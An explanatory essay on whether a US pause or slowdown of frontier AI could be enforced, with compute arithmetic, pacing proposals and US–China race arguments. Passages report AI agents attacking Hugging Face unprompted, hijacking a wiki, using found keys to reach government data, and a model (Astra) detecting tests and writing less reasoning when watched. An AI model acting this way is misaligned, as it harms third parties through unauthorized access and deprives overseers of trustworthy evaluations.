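# Could a US pause on frontier AI be enforced, and would foreign chips or the idea of a new space race defeat it?

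## What a pause would stop, and how the question reached Washington

A pause on frontier AI would halt the training of models more capable than those that already exist, but people could keep using the existing ones. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability any developer has reached. At the end of 2026, the frontier models are the strongest systems of a few American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with Chinese developers some months behind.

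During 2026 the heads of several of these companies asked for slower development, and President Donald Trump refused, saying that China would take the lead. Their disagreement involves two separate questions. The first is whether the US government could make its own companies stop and know that they had stopped. The second is whether Chinese developers would then use their chips, and what they learn from American models, to catch up and pass them. Washington might be able to enforce a halt but lose its lead as a result, or it might be far enough ahead to slow down but have no legal means of making companies do so. A government convinced that it is in a new space race may also refuse to stop even if the number of chips on each side would allow it.

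### Training, inference and chips

An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training is the process that sets them. In the first stage, pretraining, software repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting huge amounts of text and other data. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), this is the slowest and most expensive stage of building a large language model. Later stages teach the model to follow instructions and reward it for solving problems. Inference is the running of a finished model, for example to answer a user's question, and it doesn't change the weights.

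Both jobs run on AI chips, processors that carry out a great many simple multiplications and additions at the same time. Engineers count the work in FLOP, where one FLOP is one floating-point calculation, and they use the word compute both for the total and for the processing power behind it. Four quantities fix the size of a training run:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of that speed achieved × time

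The H100, a chip Nvidia released in 2022, has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second at the numerical precision common in training. No large run sustains that peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. If a developer runs 100,000 H100s for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at 40 percent of peak speed, the total is 10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6, or about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. A single H100 working at the same efficiency would need about 25,000 years, which is why the largest runs use so many chips. The demand keeps rising because each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute used for the previous one, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*

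Under this formula, a developer with half the chips can reach the same total in twice the time, which matters for anyone drafting a ban. It also matters that the formula leaves out algorithmic progress, the improvements in method that reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Because of that progress, a law that forbids training runs above some threshold, say 10^26 FLOP, permits increasingly capable models as the years pass, unless someone keeps lowering the threshold.

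Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak speed by that of the H100. Nvidia's H20, which the company slowed down to comply with US export rules for China, counts as about 0.15 of an H100. The measure is somewhat crude because it ignores memory. The H20 has more memory than the original H100 and moves data in and out of it faster, which matters a lot for inference (running finished models), so 0.15 understates its value to a company that mainly does inference.

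The same chips can train a model and answer customers' questions on the same day, and a pause would leave them all in place. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, only 27 percent of it on serving paid use. The other 73 percent covered training, research and free users. A pause would not affect free users, so the share it would idle is below 73 percent, though how far below is unknown. An inspector who counts the chips in a building can learn how much training the owner could do, but not whether the owner is doing any.

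### Five proposals that go by similar names

Politicians, executives and journalists have used "pause" and "slowdown" for at least five different things.

| Proposal | What stops | What continues | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer testing before release | Public release of a new model, for weeks or months | Training, and use of the model inside the company | Developers that release models in the United States |
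| A cap on research compute (pacing) | Part of the work on stronger models | Training at a lower speed | American developers, or those of all democracies |
| A US-only halt | Training of stronger models under US jurisdiction | Training everywhere else | Every developer subject to US law |
| A halt agreed with China | Training of stronger models in both countries | Training in third countries | Developers in both countries, with each government checking the other |
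| A worldwide halt | Training of stronger models anywhere | Use of existing models | Every government, and anyone with enough chips |

Longer testing is the mildest of these, and Washington has already imposed something like it. Fortune (2026) reported that once officials had looked at the abilities of GPT-5.6, OpenAI had to postpone the model's general release and limit access to it by tier. ChinaTalk does not count such delays as pacing, because capabilities keep growing at the same rate inside the labs. That seems right. Delaying a release keeps a dangerous model from the public but does not protect against an accident inside the lab.

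Pacing means deliberately running frontier research below its maximum speed. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes it from a pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The distinction is less sharp than he suggests. According to UA.News' account of his later proposals, a pacing law could either limit the computing power that companies devote to raising capabilities, or forbid them to train or deploy models beyond a certain level of capability until adequate safeguards exist. He prefers the second form, with a regulator setting the levels. A compute limit would slow every company a little all the time, but a capability limit would let a company go at full speed until it reached the limit and then stop it until the safeguards existed, which amounts to a conditional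 pause.

Pacing can also restrict methods, to guard against recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds better versions of itself without human guidance. Amodei proposes starting with a period of about 60 to 90 days in which a company may not use a much more powerful new model to improve its successors. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

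A halt in the United States alone has fewer prominent advocates. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, came close to calling for one in November 2026. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes her as writing that Congress must "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and reports that she also wrote that it must ban artificial superintelligence. An act of Congress would bind only developers under American law. Its drafters would have to decide whether it covered American companies' data centers abroad and foreign companies that rent American chips.

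Anthropic itself has proposed a pause that both the United States and China would have to join. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), a critical Chinese analysis, describes the company's June proposal as a suspension that laboratories in several countries would begin together, under the same conditions and with effective verification, meaning that each party can check that the others are keeping the agreement.

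Fudan University objects that no global arrangement could cover the thousands of startups, university laboratories and open-source groups that also develop AI. This is true of AI in general, but the objection is much weaker against a halt with a training threshold near the frontier, because hardly any startup or university could assemble 100,000 H100s for three months. Such a halt would mainly need to cover the few companies and governments with very large chip stocks. As algorithms improve, though, training a given model takes fewer chips, so a worldwide halt that had to last a decade would face many more potential violators than one that had to last a year.

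### From the 2023 letter to December 2026

The first widely noticed call for a pause came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter. Its signers asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The laboratories did not pause. Amodei now says that the idea made little sense at the time because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have had little to study during a pause.

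Anthropic revived the idea on June 4, 2026, in a report called *When AI Builds Itself*. According to Fudan University's summary, the company warned that recursive self-improvement could arrive within two years. It cited its own records, which showed that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026 and that engineers were merging about eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024. Anthropic added that one laboratory stopping alone would accomplish much less than a joint halt. Fudan University emphasizes that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing three days before the report and released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, five days after it. The timing is a fair reason to suspect the company's motives, but those motives don't affect whether a joint halt would work.

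Employees across the industry followed on July 28 with an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signers at launch, drawn from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support work with other countries on the technical and political means "to deliberately pace the frontier". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that the signers had not called for a stop or a pause. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, read the letter as a plea to prepare the means of slowing down without using them yet. The signers turned to Washington because the companies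 face what Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company might prefer that all of them slow down but loses ground if it slows down alone.

In an essay published on September 12, Amodei said he now wanted the slowing to begin, and gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, chiefly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. He thought that slowing down might give safety research an extra year or two, and he proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democratic countries would agree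 on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support because some forms of coordination are "legally challenging". Finally, the United States and other democracies would seek an understanding with authoritarian governments.

The essay also links a US slowdown to competition with China. In a passage quoted in Zilan Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Amodei writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's, since beyond that point Chinese projects pull ahead. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none of them had a clear answer.

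Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who founded the developer of the Grok models, both supported Amodei within days, but Trump did not. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* quotes him telling reporters that the United States was leading China, "and, frankly, I want to keep it that way". A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman dismissed the talk of a Chinese threat as fearmongering. Even so, the two governments agreed to talk before the end of the month. After Trump received Xi Jinping in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

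The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, though VOA noted that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the aims of the dialogue as Bessent described them before the trip. They range from preventing misunderstandings to warning the other side of serious incidents, and do not include a limit on training. At the summit, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

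On November 30 Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "substantial", given that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. UA.News reports that smaller research runs continued, so this was only a partial halt at one company. In the essay announcing the delay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for federal legislation but again rejected stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed adjustable limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. UA.News notes that they did not specify what the government would do or what would happen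 to a company that broke the rules.

The politics may be about to change. Trump's party lost ground in the November midterm elections, and Lotz reports growing calls for restrictions on AI as the balance of power in Washington shifts. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

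## The case against stopping while China continues

The American leaders best placed to order a pause reject the idea, and the reason they give most often is China. "Whoever wins AI wins," Trump told reporters on September 13, 2026, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, according to News' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026). There is a fuller argument behind the slogan, and Trump, Vice President JD Vance, House Speaker Mike Johnson and Treasury Secretary Bessent have each stated parts of it. Put together, it goes like this:

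- The American lead over China is short.
- China would not stop if the United States did.
- A lead in AI brings lasting military and economic advantage.
- A country that loses the lead will find it hard to regain.
- A US pause would therefore increase the danger it is meant to reduce.

Bessent has defended every step at one time or another. The others rely on one or two.

### How much time a US stop would gain

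In April 2026 Bessent put the American lead at three to six months, according to the Miami Herald's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*. Johnson relies mainly on this point. In a March speech (Office of the Speaker of the House, 2026), he told technology executives that the window for American leadership "will not stay open indefinitely". In September he warned on CNN that "China will overlap us" if the government began to regulate, as Murphy (2026) reported in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*.

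A short American lead limits what a stop can achieve. If the United States stops for good and China carries on at the same speed, the world still reaches a given dangerous level of capability when Chinese developers would have reached it anyway. The stop delays that by the length of the American lead, which is three to six months on Bessent's figure, and a Chinese company gets there first. This is probably the best argument against stopping while China continues, and it doesn't require hostile intent on China's part. It does assume that China's speed is independent of American work. If Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models, a US stop would slow them too, and the delay would be longer than the lead.

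The argument also depends on China continuing. "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," Bessent said, according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. Vance has made the same assumption. Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn't Real* quotes his worry that Americans who paused for safety could find themselves "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

Neither man offered much evidence about Chinese intentions. NDTV Profit quotes Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, as saying that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", but Gao does not speak for the government. Incentives are a better reason to expect China to continue. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* asks whether Beijing would pause while American firms held a lead. A pause then would keep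 China in second place, so Beijing has a reason to refuse. If the United States paused alone, China would have a chance to take the lead.

Bessent's remark covers only the prediction that China would ignore a US stop. An opponent of any deal with China also has to argue that China would break an agreement. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the AI risk consultancy Gladstone AI, comes closer to arguing this in an interview with Shapira, *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*. He says that any deal must make sure China stops, and that nobody has the technology to verify this with confidence today. He still expects Trump and Xi to negotiate directly after an AI accident that kills large numbers of people.

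Bessent also argues that the lead makes China willing to negotiate. *美财长大放厥词* (2026), a hostile article on the Chinese news site Guancha, quotes him as saying in June that China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead. He may be right about talks, but his argument is hard to reconcile with the point about second place, because the same lead gives Beijing a reason not to accept a freeze. The dialogue since then is consistent with both views. It has included exchanges on model testing but no commitment to slow down, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

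### What a lead is worth

Homeland Security News Wire quotes the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, "Winning the Race", as claiming that whichever country builds the biggest AI ecosystem will set the world's technical standards and gain "broad economic and military benefits". An ecosystem here means the chips, models and software that other people build on. Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, has warned that a country behind China on AI would fall behind in everything else too. Amodei agrees about the stakes, writing in an essay quoted by TechRadar that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger". Both supporters and opponents of slowing down can therefore accept that falling behind China would be harmful.

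Bessent goes much further than most. He said on September 8 that if China were to pull away on AI, "then nothing else would matter", and indicated that even the large US defense budget would not protect the country, according to Bloomberg's *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*.

Cyberattacks are the clearest example of how a lead in AI could become a military advantage. Anthropic's Mythos model is very good at finding vulnerabilities in software, and a country whose models are a generation ahead could find the holes in a rival's networks before the rival did. But that alone would fall far short of making the rival's defense budget useless, because defenders repair holes and a rival six months behind would have an equally good model six months later. The temporary advantage becomes lasting only if the leader uses it to do something irreversible, or if the lead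 grows by itself.

Bessent thinks the lead grows. In the April remarks he called Mythos a "step function change" and compared it to going from the tenth power of a number to the twelfth, after which "it's very difficult to catch up". But exponential growth alone doesn't widen the ratio between the two countries. If capability doubles every six months in both, the country that is six months behind is always at half the leader's level. The ratio widens only if the doubling time shortens. If it fell to one month, the same six-month lag would mean a factor of 2^6, or 64.

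Recursive self-improvement could produce a speed-up like that. The claim that a lost lead stays lost is therefore most plausible if AI is about to start improving itself, which is also what most worries the people who want to slow down. Without such a speed-up, the United States could probably stay a few months behind a Chinese leader, as Chinese companies now do behind American ones. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download them, although a Chinese company with a real lead might stop publishing its models.

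Trump's position holds only if AI is both enormously powerful and fairly easy to control. He has called the warnings "a hoax" and said that "the robots are not going to be taking over the world", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. He also believes that whoever wins AI wins. These views are compatible, since a technology can decide wars and still obey its owners.

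### Objections to regulation that are not about China

Johnson ruled out a moratorium on September 15 because "we will lose our edge to China", but said of the companies, "If they want to slow it down, they should," according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, also told the companies to slow down if their unreleased models scared them, and to stop pretending they needed permission.

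If slowing down would give China the lead, though, it would do so whether Congress ordered it or the companies chose it. The best defense of Johnson's distinction is that a company can reverse its decision as soon as a strong Chinese model appears, while Congress might take months to repeal a law. But each company also fears losing ground to its American rivals, so the freedom to slow down alone is of little use to it.

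More recently, Vance has questioned the companies' motives. In September he said their plea for regulation felt "a little bit like a Trojan horse" (Sunil 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*). Sacks spoke of regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep newer rivals out. Bessent raised the same worry before a House committee, according to Yeni Safak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. The suspicion is reasonable, but it would apply equally if China had no AI industry, and it is more a reason to look closely at how a law is written than to keep training at full speed.

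### If nobody can control the winner

A US pause would increase danger overall only if the added chance of China taking the lead, multiplied by the harm that would follow, exceeded the reduction in the chance of an AI disaster, multiplied by the harm of that disaster. Bessent said in June that the "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, as Seth (2026) reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. By Guancha's account, he placed it above fears about safety and jobs. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has made a similar comparison about military systems, asserting that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means making an AI system reliably do what its developers intend. Neither man estimated the probabilities or harms he was comparing.

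People who favor slowing down reply that a lead is worth little to a country that cannot control the system it has built. The nonprofit 80,000 Hours supports this in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* with an account of the tests on OpenAI's Astra model. Astra detected that it was in a test about half the time, so its good behavior there proved little. When testers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. The testers told OpenAI that they could not say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. If the leader in AI makes decisions this way, it could simply be the first to have an accident.

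This is a serious reply, but it supports a joint stop better than a US one. A Chinese company that reached the same level some months later would have the same trouble controlling its model, and perhaps less interest in trying. Trump answers that winning would itself help address the risks, according to ChinaTechNews' *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026). Winning could help if the winner then used its lead to work on safety before building anything stronger, but that would mean slowing down at some point, and Trump has not said when.

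Some supporters of a worldwide pause oppose stopping alone. Thezvi's *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* summarizes the case that one of them, the writer Scott Alexander, makes against SURA, or "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Alexander thinks a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, in which case a good outcome depends on having developers who take alignment seriously. If those developers stop, less careful ones will build the most powerful systems. He accepts that stopping alone could make sense to someone who thinks alignment has almost no chance of succeeding during a race. Thezvi disagrees with him, arguing that people who may be building something that kills everyone need a very good reason not to stop. Much of their dispute is over how likely alignment is to succeed without a pause. Alexander's argument gets stronger as that probability rises,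 and it applies to a careful American company with careless American rivals as much as to the United States and China.

Theft also weakens the case for racing. On September 8, the day of Bessent's warning, US government agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies of having "extracted billions of tokens" (the small units of text that models process) from American frontier models. The companies could use such outputs for distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Bessent told the House committee that distillation was "a polite scientific word for steal". If he is right, each American advance also helps Chinese companies advance, so the US gains less of a lead by speeding up. The lead may still be worth having, since a copier is behind whoever it copies. But it is hard to argue both that China depends on American models and that it would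 race ahead without them.

### Chips and ideas that pile up during a pause

One objection to pausing does not depend on China. A ban on training stronger models doesn't stop factories from making chips or researchers from finding better methods. Both accumulate during the pause, and when it ends, developers can use them all at once. Progress that would have come in small steps, with some time to study each result, comes in one jump. Writers on AI call this a compute overhang.

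Suppose, for illustration, that a developer's chip stock doubles each year and that better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability each year. The developer's effective compute, which adjusts for better methods, then quadruples each year. After a two-year pause, it could start a run with 16 times the effective compute of its last one. Without the pause, it could have trained models at 2, 4 and 8 times that earlier level along the way, and found and fixed problems in these weaker models first.

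One reply is to limit chip production as well. In the example, freezing the chip stock would leave only the gains from better methods, a factor of four over the two years. The factor would be smaller if the ban on large runs also slowed research, because researchers could no longer test ideas at full scale. If methods improved by a factor of 1.5 a year instead of two, the total gain would be a factor of 2.25.

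Limiting chip production would make today's AI scarcer and more expensive, because the same chips run existing models, which a pause is supposed to leave in use. The limit would also have to cover Chinese production, or China's stock of chips would grow while America's did not. The reply works much better for a pause that both countries join than for one the United States adopts alone.

A regulator could get some of the same benefit without restricting the factories by raising the permitted size of training runs in steps after the pause. That would split the single jump into a series of smaller ones, if the regulator resisted pressure to lift all limits at once. The overhang is also partly an advantage for a country that has stopped alone. If American companies keep buying chips during the pause, they can resume with more chips than they had when they stopped, which makes a lost lead easier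 to regain than Bessent suggests.

### Whether the money would come back

The other objection that does not depend on China is financial. Technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers, largely because they and their investors expect stronger models to earn the money back. Anthropic shows how much depends on that expectation, since most of its spending on computing does not serve paid use. If Washington forbade stronger models, investors might withdraw, and companies would cancel orders for chips and power equipment. Suppliers would close production lines, and engineers would take other jobs. Lifting the ban would not quickly restore all of this, because investors would know that Washington could impose another. Trump has claimed that strong regulation would drive the industry's leaders "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

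Companies could still sell their existing models during a pause, however, and 80,000 Hours argues that people have barely begun to use those models' capabilities. A company barred from training a successor would also save the cost of training it, and its current model would go out of date more slowly. Some companies might become more profitable for a while. Those that had borrowed heavily to build data centers for training would be in the most trouble if they could not find enough paying customers to use them. If China kept going, all of these companies would eventually face better Chinese models too, and the financial objection would then depend on China after all.

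Some advocates would welcome part of the collapse. *We're not ready* describes an ideal worldwide pause as one on "all investment in and work on" making AI more capable, so less investment in frontier research is the purpose of the policy. Another essay, *AI pause*, responds to the fear that a pause with major economic consequences would turn the public against AI safety by arguing that one pause would make a later one more likely. That may reassure people worried about safety, but the prospect of another pause would give investors a reason to stay away.

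The financial objection and the overhang objection also conflict at full strength, because chips accumulate during a pause only if companies keep buying them, and investment collapses only if they stop. Which happens depends mostly on how long investors expect the pause to last. Companies would probably keep building through a six-month pause with a fixed end date. An indefinite pause would deter investors, but it would also leave fewer new chips waiting at the end. An opponent of pausing can still make either objection, or a weaker version of both.

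### The facts in dispute

The case against stopping depends largely on factual assumptions. It assumes that the American lead is only a few months and would shrink at the same rate even if Chinese companies had no new American models to learn from. It also assumes that those companies have, or could get, enough chips to train models beyond today's frontier, and that Beijing would keep going after a US stop. Opponents of a pause who also reject a deal with China must assume that China could train in secret without being caught. Finally, the case assumes that a country that fell behind could not catch up within a few months, although followers have done so until now.

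## The case that the United States can slow down alone

Dario Amodei agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead in AI would be dangerous, but he wants American companies to start slowing down before China has agreed to anything. In his September essay, he wrote that pacing could give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". That can be true only if the United States is far enough ahead to slow down without China overtaking it. Avi Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organization Forethought, that it is, because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China.

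### Slowing down by no more than the lead

Amodei wants to slow down because AI progress has sped up and because of the attack on Hugging Face. Capabilities are growing so quickly that he fears a swarm more capable than OpenAI's, but no better aligned, could within six to 12 months take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He hopes to gain an extra year or two, which he thinks would greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

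Dario Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, so he also wants the lead to be as large as possible. He backs limits on China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and action against unauthorized distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. In his second essay, he supports three bills with the same aim, Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, according to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

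Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, according to measurements by the research group Epoch AI that ChinaTalk summarizes. Under Amodei's rule, the United States could gain roughly seven months by slowing alone, which is short of his year or two. The rest would have to come from a longer lead or from China slowing as well, which is the third step of his plan. Thezvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei allows, especially if the question is whether Chinese developers could push the frontier much further themselves.

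The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that Amodei asks the country to slow down and to widen its lead at the same time. These aims conflict less than they seem to, because a lead grows if the follower loses more speed than the leader. The newspaper also cites a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In the version closest to Amodei's plan, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints. The laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see an AI catastrophe as worse, and cutting its chip supply does not have that effect. But this finding is about what the laggard wants to do, and it would still need chips to sprint.

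I think Qian raises the harder problem for Amodei. People in Washington told her they would be more comfortable with pacing if the United States were further ahead. One obvious way to get further ahead is to push American AI forward, including through recursive self-improvement, which is what Amodei most wants to slow. A government that widened its lead that way might never slow down.

### From more chips to faster research

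Parrack assumes that pacing AI development has safety benefits and asks only whether the United States can do it without falling behind. He considers measures such as capping research compute while letting companies continue to deploy AI. His central claim is that the United States leads by a few months in research and by several years in compute, so it can give up some of its research lead without losing its compute lead.

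Other estimates of the compute ratio are similar to his nine to one. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77 percent of total compute capacity and China 12 percent, or a little over six to one. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put the ratio at ten to one and estimated that this amounted to a lead of one to two years.

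A laboratory with more chips can do AI research faster. AI models now do part of that research, and more chips let a laboratory run more of these models and more experiments at once. The gain in speed is less than proportional because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that a leading US laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this may make its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable.

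Since the square root of 3.5 is about 1.9, his figures imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute:

relative research speed ≈ √(relative research compute)

Doubling the compute therefore makes research about 1.4 times as fast. Suppose, to keep the sum simple, that the Chinese laboratory spends all its compute on research. The American one then has choices like these:

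| Research compute, as a multiple of the Chinese laboratory's | Share of the US laboratory's compute | Research speed relative to China | Compute left for safety and security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 100% | 1.9 | 0% |
| 2 | 57% | 1.4 | 43% |
| 1 | 29% | 1.0 | 71% |

Parrack suggests something like the middle row, in which the United States uses twice as much compute for research as China and its lead still grows. On these assumptions, a US company could move more than 40% of its compute to safety and security and still make as much progress in 12 months as its Chinese rival would in 17.

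He would spend some of the time gained on securing the models. Frontier laboratories are not on course to protect themselves against a foreign state, and China could wipe out much of the American lead overnight by stealing a model's weights or the methods behind it. That risk exists whether a country races or slows down, but Parrack's summary of his argument leaves out that a slowdown would keep a stolen model close to the best in the world for longer. When the frontier moves fast, a stolen model is out of date within months. The security work would therefore have to come early in the slowdown.

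Pacing might also slow development less than it appears to, because accidents cause delays too. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. Its agents took over a German software wiki to use as a message board, used keys they found online to pull US Census data, and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations about such activity. Parrack thinks a steadier pace could avoid these setbacks and might even be as fast as a sprint. That is possible, but the evidence comes mostly from one company, and nobody knows how many of the setbacks a slower schedule would have prevented.

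### Seventeen to one

Parrack's second argument would hold even if the first failed. Running finished models also takes compute, so if American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could still run about nine times as many copies. He thinks this would be enough to put several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker and still outnumber China everywhere else.

The US advantage in compute for running models can be greater than nine to one. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9. If China uses half a unit for research, it has half a unit left to run models. If one American laboratory uses the same amount for research, the United States has 8.5 units left, 17 times as much as China.

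That calculation includes only one American laboratory, but several American companies compete at the frontier, and each would want to keep up. If *n* laboratories each use half a unit, the ratio is (9 − 0.5*n*) / 0.5, or 18 − *n*. If each uses a full unit, to stay ahead of China rather than level with it, the ratio is 18 − 2*n*.

| US laboratories | Each matches China's research compute | Each spends twice as much as China |
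|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 to 1 | 16 to 1 |
| 3 | 15 to 1 | 12 to 1 |
| 5 | 13 to 1 | 8 to 1 |

The advantage is large in every row. With RAND's lower estimate of the compute ratio and a single American laboratory, it would be about 12 to 1. I am more doubtful of Parrack's remark that each laboratory could match China with a small fraction of its own compute. If five laboratories shared all nine units equally, each would have 1.8, and half a unit is 28 percent of that. The real share would probably be higher, since many American chips belong to other companies.

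The 17 to 1 ratio is a reasonable measure of how much AI each country could run, but a poor measure of how much military or industrial power each would get from it. More copies of a good model help directly with finding and repairing holes in software, though an attacker needs only one hole that the defenders have missed. Chips are only one of many inputs to making drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, points out that somebody also has to source minerals, build factories and train engineers. China is strong in much of this. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* notes that China accounts for 54 percent of the world's industrial robot installations, and argues that the economic advantage goes to whoever spreads AI through industry first. Astral Codex Ten, which otherwise sides with Parrack, also expects China to do best in applications.

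### Does research speed follow compute?

There is fairly wide agreement that compute helps research. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that the country with the most compute can run the experiments that produce better methods, which then improve its next models. Chinese laboratories are short of chips and, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, have had to turn to algorithmic and engineering solutions. This shows that they have a strong motive to economize, but not that they innovate faster. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, as reported by ChinaTalk, sees little reason to expect laboratories with less compute to find improvements sooner than those with more. Chinese improvements also spread to American companies.

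The size of the effect is much less certain. If American laboratories did research 1.9 times as fast as Chinese ones, their lead would grow by almost 11 months every year. A few years of that would have left China several years behind, but Epoch measures an average gap of seven months. The Cipher Brief claims that the gap has shrunk from more than a year to two or three months.

One explanation is fast-following. American laboratories may do research much faster, but their discoveries reach China, so the lead never builds up. The other is that compute mattered less when people did nearly all the research. Parrack expects more compute to bring a greater advantage in speed as AI models take over more of the work, which would make 1.9 a forecast for a period that is only now beginning. Both explanations are plausible, but either way the size of the lead so far doesn't confirm the figure, and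 a government that slowed down because of it would be relying on an unconfirmed relationship.

### How the compute advantage could disappear

Parrack considers three ways his argument could fail. The first is that China pools its compute and the United States can't. Beijing might order its companies to hand their chips to a single project while American companies kept competing. If China's leading laboratory now holds half of the country's compute, pooling would double what it has. The American laboratory's compute advantage would then fall from 3.5 times to 1.75 times, which would make its research about 1.3 times as fast as China's. If the Chinese laboratory holds 29 percent or less, the advantage would vanish. But if China put every chip into research, it would have none left to run its models. In his deployment calculation, Parrack already allows for China putting half its total compute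 into research, and the United States is still far ahead.

The second possibility is that export controls fail while the United States is slowing down. Suppose that China's compute tripled and America's stayed the same. The United States would still have a comfortable lead, with a national ratio of 3 to 1 and a deployment ratio of 5 to 1. But the advantage of one American laboratory over one Chinese one would fall to about 1.2 to 1, and its research would be only 8 percent faster. The research argument therefore depends much more on export controls than the deployment argument does. In one of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, Washington leaves the loopholes in the controls open and Chinese companies catch up. Weak controls would also hurt a country that was racing, but one that was pacing would have a smaller lead in models to fall back on. It would also have to keep buying chips, because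 a compute ratio of 9 to 1 would not last if pacing frightened off the investors who pay for them.

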